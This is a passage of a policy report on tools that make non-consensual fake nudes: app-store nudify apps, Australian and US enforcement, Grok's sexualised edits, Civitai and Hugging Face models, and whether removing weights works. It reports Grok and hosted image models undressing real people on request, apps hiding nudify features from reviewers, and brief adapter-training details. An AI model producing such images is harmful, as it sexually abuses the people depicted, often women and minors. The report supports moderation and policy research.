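Nudifying did not grow more than tenfold between April and October. The October search terms included general ones such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up some of the most popular apps in the stores. A general editor with a hundred million users counts in full if a tester can get one undressed picture out of it, even though most of its users have never tried to make one.

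The January report's download figures for individual apps show the difference. One app with ready-made templates for removing clothes had just over 10,000 downloads. An app for trying on outfits, which produced a topless picture after a dismissible warning, had more than 10 million. The tests show what an app can do, and the download figures count people who installed it for any reason. Nobody has published how many people used these apps to undress someone.

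The counts also cover more than nudity. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the October tally includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie. Such images can humiliate the women in them and arguably break Google's rules, but they would often fall outside laws on intimate images.

Campaigners have exaggerated the revenue figure further. Users paid the apps $3.9 billion, but Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the two companies made that amount from nudifying apps. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, most of it presumably from people using the apps for ordinary photo editing.

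A narrower test gives a better idea of how common the capability is. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swap apps from the two stores. According to Indicator, 109 (70%) could make a fake nude, 16 refused some attempts, and the other 30 evidently refused them all. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an audit with the same 70% figure as evidence that most face-swap services have no technical safeguards against nudity. The 30 apps that refused show that developers can add such safeguards, so a store could reasonably require them of every face-swap app. That would do more than removing the apps that a reporter happens to find.

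### October and November: blocked searches and hidden features

By October 2026, Apple's and Google's app stores had begun blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). The report describes four new accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy, two on each store, with parental controls switched on for one account per store. With or without the controls, the accounts could still be used to find and download dozens of nudifying apps through other searches. Both stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings, so a developer who doesn't mention an app's sexual features can get it rated as suitable for children.

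The investigation also found that apps kept running on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. Google can disable harmful apps on users' phones, a capability it built to combat malware, but it evidently had not used it here.

Three days after the project asked Apple for comment, the company banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" in its review guidelines and tightened its rules on hidden features. Apple said some developers add nudifying functions only after their apps have passed review, a tactic it called "bait-and-switch".

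The clearest example of that tactic emerged two weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* investigation into more than 400 connected apps and web domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, found that each app, when installed, sent a server the user's language, an identifier and information about how the user had reached the app. The server then returned either the harmless version or one that made sexual fakes from uploaded photos. Arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement seems to have been one trigger for the sexual version.

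*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 of the apps, a small part of the total of 400, which also includes web domains that no app store can delist.

Notice and takedown works poorly against an app like this. If a victim reports it, the store's reviewer installs it directly from the store, sees pet portraits and has good reason to reject the complaint. The reviewer would need to follow the route the victim took, including the advertisement. All three of the project's inspections started from searches inside the stores, so they probably missed such apps too, which would make their counts too low.

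### Australia: six websites withdrawn, three of them back

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has the fullest published enforcement record against nudifying websites. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company for failing to prevent the creation of child abuse material. The company's three services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. eSafety (2025) linked the services to cases in schools and objected that the company marketed options for undressing "any girl". By November the company had blocked Australian users.

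According to eSafety (2026), a new owner had relaunched the three services by May 2026, with mandatory age checks. Meanwhile, Australian traffic to another service, run from Argentina, had risen sharply over about six months, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month in March. That rise overlaps with the absence of the first three services, so some of their users may have moved there. But even if all of the 40,000 visits came from those users, they would make up less than half of the 100,000 visits that the three services had lost. The remaining users may have stopped, or gone to sites that eSafety has not counted.

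The Argentine provider did not answer eSafety's first approach. In May the regulator gave it 14 days to introduce age checks, under a code that took effect in March. On 26 June, according to MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026), eSafety announced that this service and two associated ones had blocked Australian users. The main service had 50,000 visits a month before the order, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. The landing pages are still visible, but their content is blurred and there is no way to log in. A seventh service had promised to comply within three weeks.

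eSafety concludes that the seven most-used nudifying services in Australia have all either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. It has not published visits after any of these actions, so nobody outside the agency can say how far total use fell. The sites also continue to operate for people elsewhere, and an Australian with a VPN could presumably still reach them.

Services comply by checking that their users are adults. This should make it harder for pupils to make fake nudes of classmates, but it doesn't protect a woman from an adult colleague. The requirement falls well short of a ban, since the three relaunched services met the regulator's demands and went back to selling fake nudes.

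The number of children who report fakes of themselves could be one outcome measure. eSafety said in September 2025 that reports of digitally altered images from under-18s had more than doubled over 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four in five of these reports involved girls or women. The agency's announcements in November, May and June do not update that count. A fall would be good evidence for the policy, though publicity about the scheme could increase reports even while abuse declined.

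eSafety does not name the services, so as not to promote them. The German experience with kino.to, where press coverage seems to have taught viewers about alternatives, suggests this is sensible, although it also prevents independent researchers from checking the traffic figures.

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the regulator has since gained the power to send notices ordering the removal or blocking of any tool "predominantly designed or used" for making fake nudes. This is a takedown procedure for tools, in which the regulator sends the notice. The words "or used" allow action against an app with an innocent description if most of its users use it to make fake nudes. The rule would not cover a general editor that a small minority misuses.

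### American letters, lawsuits and seizures

David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, had already pursued nudifying websites when he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple had removed several by the next day (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). The Tech Transparency Project got a similar result from an email and a news story, so the legal threat may have added little. A legal threat could matter more for apps that a store wants to keep, since a prosecutor's evidence can also start the 30-day period in California's AB 621.

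In its May 2026 warning letters to 12 nudifying companies, the FTC asked for much less. It demanded a process for removing images but not the closure of any tool. The week before, the FTC (2026) had written about the same duty to 15 large platforms, including Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Those letters also concerned images, not the apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

The domains that the US seized in June 2026 belonged to sites that published intimate images, so the seizures are evidence about removing images but not about removing the software that makes them. Seizing a domain also removes only the address. An operator who still has the files can put them up under another domain name, although visitors then have to find it.

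In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong firm to stop it from advertising nudifying apps on Meta's platforms, but such advertising continued. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported thousands of advertisements for nudifying apps that carried the name of one of Meta's advertising partners in China. The network of disguised apps also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, though Meta says it banned that network's operator in 2025. Without a count of the advertisements before and after the lawsuit, it is impossible to say whether Meta reduced them or only pushed them to other accounts.

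### The companies behind a nudifying website

A nudifying website usually depends on several ordinary companies, any of which could cut it off. In July 2025 Indicator examined 85 such sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Many also took payments through mainstream services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, also covers the services people use to find the tools, such as search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online forums.

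These companies are better targets for a notice than the operators. They have addresses, lawyers and rules against this use, and each serves many sites, so a notice to one large host could affect dozens of tools. A notice to an anonymous operator might not arrive, and would affect only one tool if it did.

Losing some services would hurt a site more than losing others. A site that loses Google's sign-in button can switch to email and password logins the same day, while a payment service is probably the hardest to replace. Indicator's figures describe dependence at one moment, so they don't show how sites respond to losing a service. The closest evidence is the case of MrDeepfakes, which closed after a company withdrew a critical service. Activity on the other sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked did not fall after the closure.

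Complaining to the supplier of the AI model is sometimes the most effective option. In April the Tech Transparency Project found an app in Apple's store that produced a topless picture using xAI's Grok. The app's developer, in Tokyo, said he had "no idea" the model would do this and tightened the app's settings. With one change, xAI could also have blocked such requests from every app that uses its model, because the model runs on xAI's servers.

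### Grok and the app stores

Grok is the hardest case for the stores because undressing people is a small part of what it does. X users can ask the chatbot questions in public threads, and it replies there. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, and within weeks users were getting Grok to edit other people's photos to show women and children in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images in that period.

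Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. When the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's store for "nudify" in January, Grok was the first result after the advertisement. Neither company removed either app. Both apps were still available when the project published its findings on 27 January, and Sherman complained on 3 December that the stores still carried Grok.

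On 9 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California were investigating, so the campaign to delist it was one of several pressures on X. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app rejected requests to undress women, and the project left it out of the count.

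Grok, the chatbot on X, was less strict. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) analysed about two million public Grok conversations collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. One of the researchers checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

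The true rate may be somewhat higher. The flagging model's reported recall of 98.5% on a test set implies that it missed about one case among the 100 conversations it had labeled harmless. If it missed cases equally often in the 47,398 conversations that nobody checked by hand, there would be about 470 more, and the overall rate would be about 4%. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss. The 1,436 conversations whose pictures had vanished could also raise the rate, since users or X may have deleted the worst ones. If all of them were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

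All of these conversations took place after X's January limits, and the researchers have no comparable sample from before, so their figure shows that the limits did not end the abuse but not whether they reduced it. The study also uses a broad definition. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of the confirmed cases and to remove clothes or show more nudity in 42%, and a conversation could include both. Many of the resulting pictures would not be nudes, so requests to remove them under the Take It Down Act might fail.

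The same figures help to explain why Apple and Google left Grok in their stores. About 97% of the image conversations contained no confirmed abuse, and only 2.5% of all the conversations the researchers collected involved images, so confirmed abuse appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,300. If the stores applied their rules to Grok as strictly as to a small face-swap app, people who had never misused it would lose the app for a widely used chatbot, or for a whole social network, and the tool would still be available in a web browser. But in January the stores removed dozens of small general-purpose apps for doing what Grok had done on a far larger scale. It is difficult to find a principle in either company's rules that separates them, so the size of the developer is the likelier explanation.

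Fontana and colleagues' data suggest banning repeat offenders, which X could do without a store's help. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who asked more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. The DMCA requires a host to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and a similar rule would suit Grok. Only subscribers can generate images through the Grok account, so X presumably has their payment details, which would make it harder for banned users to return under a new name.

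## Counts and case reports from model repositories: what happened to removed weights

Grok runs on xAI's servers, but copies of a model downloaded from a repository keep working after the repository deletes the files. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on how many people already have a copy and how easily others can find one.

### A census of models that depict real people

The fullest count comes from Civitai, where uploaders label their models with searchable tags. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the public record of every model tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads in total. About 80% of the models also carried the tag for LoRA adapters.

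That is an average of about 433 downloads per model, but the 100 most popular models together had 1,432,393, nearly a tenth of the total, or about 14,300 each. The other 34,339 averaged 392, and the typical model probably had fewer, because the more popular ones raise that average too. So when Civitai deletes an ordinary celebrity adapter, perhaps a few hundred people already have the file. Some downloads will be repeats or automated, and some people will have deleted their copy, but anyone who still has the file can post it again.

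By the same figures, people downloaded celebrity models about 573,000 times a month on average over those 26 months. If downloads continued at that rate, a ban that stopped half of them would prevent more than 3 million a year.

Nearly all the people depicted are women. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. For a second sample, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two open-weight model families, and left out those with few downloads. Based on the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

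Some of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models tagged "Celebrity" also had an Instagram tag, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone with so few followers is unlikely to have an agent or lawyer checking Civitai for adapters that depict them.

The census counts models of real people, whether or not they were made for sexual images. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and inferred each uploader's purpose from tags and descriptions. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders hid their purpose. Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban a model that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest sample images. Their suspicion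 is plausible, since a user can combine an adapter for a face with a larger model trained on pornography. Some of the 14.9 million downloads were surely for fan art or jokes, but nobody can say how many.

The count also depends on uploaders tagging their models accurately, and it leaves out models that people shared privately. During the research, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose own image models are closed, but the figures came from public records.

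Uploading was concentrated among a few accounts. One posted 975 of the models, nearly 3% of the total, while 1,397 of the 2,804 uploaders posted just one model each. Hawkins and colleagues recommend banning the most active uploaders, which would remove far more models per decision than handling notices about single files. A banned uploader could open another account, but would have to rebuild a following and post hundreds of files again.

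Civitai did appear to enforce its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors well, as the researchers found no model in their census designed to produce them. Civitai had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-made child abuse material, and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues take this as evidence that removal can work if the host looks for the material itself. The figures are Civitai's own and don't include anything it missed, but they do suggest that the celebrity models stayed up because the site allowed them rather than because it couldn't find them.

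### Civitai's ban and the archive that followed

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 because its payment companies had been pressing it for some time, not because of a wave of notices from the people depicted. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes an earlier step, in which Civitai stopped uploaders from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. This was not enough, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor and would pause card payments from 23 May.

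On 22 May, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, however mild. It said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish within the week. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act had become law three days earlier, but it didn't cover models and its removal duty was still a year away, so the payment companies' deadline better explains the haste.

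The ban affected many files at once. 404 Media's author page for Emanuel Maiberg mentions data showing that Civitai had hosted more than 50,000 models of real people. Even a diligent complainant would have needed years to report that many one at a time, and most of the people depicted probably never knew the models existed.

Users had begun saving the models before Civitai deleted them. They started organising on Discord earlier in May, when the site first indicated that payment pressure would force changes, and sped up after the announcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found in July 2025 that they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short time to retrieve their work before deleting it. That is fair to someone who made an adapter of a consenting friend, but any advance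 warning also helps people who want to keep the files in circulation.

Keeping them takes little storage. If an adapter for an image model of that generation takes up 150 megabytes, which is plausible, 5,000 of them need 750 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. All 50,000 would need about 7.5 terabytes, which fits on a large one.

If both counts are roughly right, about a tenth of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Private copies of nearly all the others must exist, and some will have gone to other sites. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the re-uploaded tenth would account for much more than a tenth of the use. The ban was still a loss for people who wanted a particular obscure adapter, and Maiberg expected it to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

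Many creators moved their models to a rival site, which then faced the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July the rival restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, describing the change as temporary. Payment companies could thus put pressure on each specialist site the models moved to. Hugging Face serves the whole AI industry and was worth more than $4.5 billion at the time, with Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors, so a card processor is much less likely to drop it over a few thousand adapters.

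### What Hugging Face did with reports

Hugging Face's rules already covered the archive. Its content policy bars sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and Hawkins and colleagues read another clause as barring any model of a real person who hasn't consented. The company's handling of the archive is therefore a fair test of how a large repository responds to reports under its own rules.

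*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, found the models still up more than a week after 404 Media's article. One of them, which had been available for almost five months, was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had examined, and by 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the handful of users who had uploaded most of the celebrity models. Its spokesperson asked anyone who knew of such content to report it, but did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company itself was looking for the material.

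Nobody appears to have published a recount of the 5,000. The closest thing is a second investigation from June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, which found that the company had removed some of the tools from the 2025 reports but still hosted many others. Hugging Face seems to have acted on only some of the URLs it received and taken no action against the accounts behind them. A repeat-infringer policy like the one in section 512 would have covered those accounts.

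Hugging Face has been inconsistent about other models too. While Joe Biden was president, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the company had removed models of the Chinese president's voice but left up models that did essentially the same thing with Biden's. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in October 2026 the company took down an altered general-purpose model that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up.

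In 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner told Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from it and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November eSafety announced that Hugging Face had since changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. The Australian standard for repositories legally obliges the company to enforce those terms.

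In Australia, a report about a model used to make abuse images of children therefore has legal force even if the file contains no such image, but a report about an adapter made to depict an adult does not, because the standard covers only the most serious material. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), prepared for a parliamentary hearing, states that platforms removed the pictures in 75% of the 567 cases in which the regulator sent them an informal complaint. It gives no equivalent figure for models, so there is no way to tell how often Hugging Face has enforced its new terms.

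### Tools that run on the repository itself

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web apps, most of them free, that let people try a model in a browser without installing anything. For someone who wants a fake nude, a Space can work just like a nudifying website.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task in June 2026. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these had any check on what they produced, and none checked what users put in. The researchers also asked the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-made photograph, and seven did so on a plain request.

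They then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, and an AI model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of those, 83% (about 61% of all requests) aimed to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. About one sexual request in 15 involved a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That is doubtful, because every request failed and a user who reworded one and tried again would count more than once. For good privacy reasons, they logged nothing that identified users, so they can't tell whether the requests came from hundreds of people or a few dozen persistent ones. They also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment is good evidence that people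 commonly try to use ordinary photo-editing Spaces for abuse, but it doesn't show that 73% of users do.

The classifier recognised the person shown in only 3.6% of the requests, and no repository would have an adapter for most of the other people. A modern image-editing model doesn't need an adapter, because the user supplies a single photograph. Civitai's ban removed the files that let users search for a person by name, but the tools in these tests would work on anybody. A repository can't find these tools by looking for names or faces, and each has many harmless uses.

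Deleting a Space, like shutting down a nudifying website, stops the tool for everyone who used it there. The builder can set it up elsewhere, but visitors, who came because it was free and needed no installation, would have to find it again. The EU's ban on nudifying systems also fits a Space better than a weights file alone, because a Space includes an interface. Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police's portal for reporting illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

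US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July. In the letter, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asks how many tools the company has identified as able to make non-consensual intimate images, how many it has removed, and how a person can report that a hosted tool was used on them. With the first two answers, outsiders could calculate a removal rate for the first time. She also asks about the company's reported statement that it can't technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

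A week later AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. Testing an app once is much easier than inspecting everything its users do with it, so the prototype does not refute what Hugging Face reportedly said. But a host doesn't need to watch every request to find the apps without safeguards. It could test each new Space before listing it, and ask the developer to add a filter if the app undresses someone in the test.

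### General-purpose models that their makers or hosts withdrew

An adapter for one actress has few legitimate users, and a photo-editing Space is easy to replace. More people lose a useful tool when a general-purpose model is removed, and they have more reason to save copies. Five withdrawals give some idea of what happens after such a removal.

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, trained an open-weight language model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He had the model post there more than 30,000 times and put its weights on Hugging Face. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how the company, which then had no content policy for such a case, worked out its response in public. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed keeping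 the model online with stronger warnings but removing its web demo and one-click deployment. This would have stopped casual visitors from using the model on the site but still let people with technical skills download the weights. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale think such cases are difficult because a model is both a tool and something that can contain content.

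In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent copyright notices against some of the pages that helped people get the files, but the leaked copies stayed in circulation. In July Meta released the next version for anyone to download. The notices may have kept some companies from building on the leaked weights, since a company has more reason to fear a lawsuit than an anonymous hobbyist does.

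In April 2024, Microsoft deleted its own language model WizardLM 2 from Hugging Face promptly after finding that the developers had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model and were sharing it again, as Gagnon and colleagues relate. Microsoft had released it under an open-source licence and, like yuzu's developers, could not withdraw the permission that the licence had given.

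Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the world's most popular image models, is the most relevant of these models to fake nudes. In late August 2024, Runway deleted it from Hugging Face without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched the file from Runway's page stopped working until their users pointed them at a copy, and other people soon uploaded copies to the same site. Some months later, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month there. Many of these downloads are probably automated, so the number of people is far smaller. Still, the deletion seems to have inconvenienced users for only a few days.

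The Dutch language model GEITje is the closest case to a takedown on request. BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, objected that its training data included pirated books, and the developer, Edwin Rijgersberg, withdrew it in January 2025. Rijgersberg had built it by further training a French open-weight model, which stayed available. As an individual developer with no company behind him, he had little reason to fight the objection, and no court ruled on whether the weights infringed copyright. Courts in Munich and London gave different answers to that question later that year.

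No one measured use before and after removal in any of these cases. Copies of LLaMA, WizardLM 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are known to have survived, but those are also the models that many people wanted. Like the famous disputes over source code, these cases probably make removal look less effective than it usually is.

### Recognising a model that comes back

An exact digital fingerprint of a picture changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual fingerprint summarises how the picture looks, so a slightly cropped or compressed copy still matches. This works because a picture harms someone through its appearance, and altering it enough to escape a good perceptual fingerprint usually makes it look different, though a skilled person can sometimes do it with a small change.

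Every number in a model's weights file can change without a user noticing any difference. Compressing the model (rounding each number so that the file fits on a smaller computer), training it further or merging it with another model defeats an exact fingerprint.

A host could instead compare the weights themselves using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree. It is 1 if the lists are the same up to scale, and typically within about 0.001 of zero for two unrelated lists of a million numbers. If a model is compressed by rounding its weights, and this shifts them by about 5% of their size, the similarity between the original and the compressed version is still about 0.999. A host that kept a copy of a deleted model could therefore recognise many altered versions of it, provided they had the same internal layout.

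| What the uploader has done | Exact fingerprint | Comparing the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the same file again | Matches | Matches |
| Compressed it | Fails | Usually matches |
| Trained it a little further | Fails | Usually matches |
| Merged it with other models | Fails | May match weakly |
| Trained a new adapter on the same photographs | Fails | Probably fails |

The first row is probably the relevant one for the Civitai archive. Archivists usually want the original file, so most of the 5,000 re-uploads were presumably unaltered. If Civitai had given Hugging Face a list of exact fingerprints when it deleted the models, Hugging Face could have blocked those files at upload without reviewing them again. Neither company seems to have proposed this, and no American law requires it.

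The last row is the hardest to deal with because anyone who can't find a deleted adapter may be able to make a new one, which matching would not detect as a copy of the old file. Guides on Civitai suggested that 20 to 30 pictures were enough to make an adapter, and one tutorial put the training time at about 15 minutes on a strong home computer.

Tracing a model's ancestry also has limited use. By January 2025 Hugging Face had more than 3,000 variants of Flux. A test showing that a file descends from Flux would not distinguish it from thousands of lawful models for illustration and design. For an image model with many legitimate uses, the host needs to know what the latest training added.

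*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), from the University of Bristol's research repository, addresses that problem for sexual abuse imagery. It considers how to tell whether an image model was trained on such material without making it produce any. An investigator who prompted a suspect model for such images would be creating illegal material, and the uploader may have disguised the words that trigger it. The paper proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including the model's weights and the early steps of image generation. In principle this could catch a newly trained adapter that is not on any list of known files, but the controlled experiments that would show the method's error rate are left for future work.

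### Friction or restraint

People who favour removal argue that most would-be abusers will not go to the trouble of using archived models. Before the ban, someone could search Civitai for an actress's name, look at sample pictures, and pay in the site's own currency to generate images there, without downloading anything. After it, they had to learn that an archive existed, find the file, and run it on a computer with a suitable graphics card. Some would have given up at each step. The larger rounds of website blocking in Britain had a similar effect on film piracy, and the people who sent requests to AI Forensics' test Spaces had evidently chosen a free web page over installing a model.

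That argument is strongest when there is no easy substitute, and substitutes have become easier to find. A public search tool for the Civitai archive soon let people find the files without looking through Hugging Face. Image-editing models have since made the archive unnecessary for anyone with a photograph of the victim. Removal can still make misuse harder in 2026, but repositories would have to remove unfiltered editing tools as well as adapters named after a person, which would affect many more lawful users.

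The opposing view is that the decision that matters is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish the weights at all. The census gives it some support. Monthly uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Flux made better pictures and was easy to adapt, so its release probably contributed to the jump. That one release may have added more of these models than several years of notices could remove.

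Gagnon and colleagues reject as defeatist the idea that a developer has no say over a model after release. They propose open-source licences that would let a developer later add restrictions, require everyone to move to a safer version, or withdraw permission altogether. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and allow time to comply, 30 days in their example. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the change as well. Gagnon and colleagues concede that some downstream users would probably not comply. A company that checks the licences of its software would stop using a withdrawn model, but a person making fake nudes at home would carry on. A repository would have a clear ground for deleting copies, which Microsoft lacked for WizardLM 2.

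Developers can also try to make a model less useful for abuse before they publish it, by removing sexual pictures from the training data or building in filters. Hawkins and colleagues recommend both but expect limited results, because users can train the missing ability back in on their own computers. If they are right, a developer can't rely on safeguards in the weights to make publication safe, and has to weigh lawful uses against abuse it can't stop later.

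Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux are already on people's computers, so a company that keeps its next image model closed prevents only the additional harm that a better model would do, and only until another developer publishes a comparable one. A repository can at least act on the files it hosts without needing other companies to do the same.
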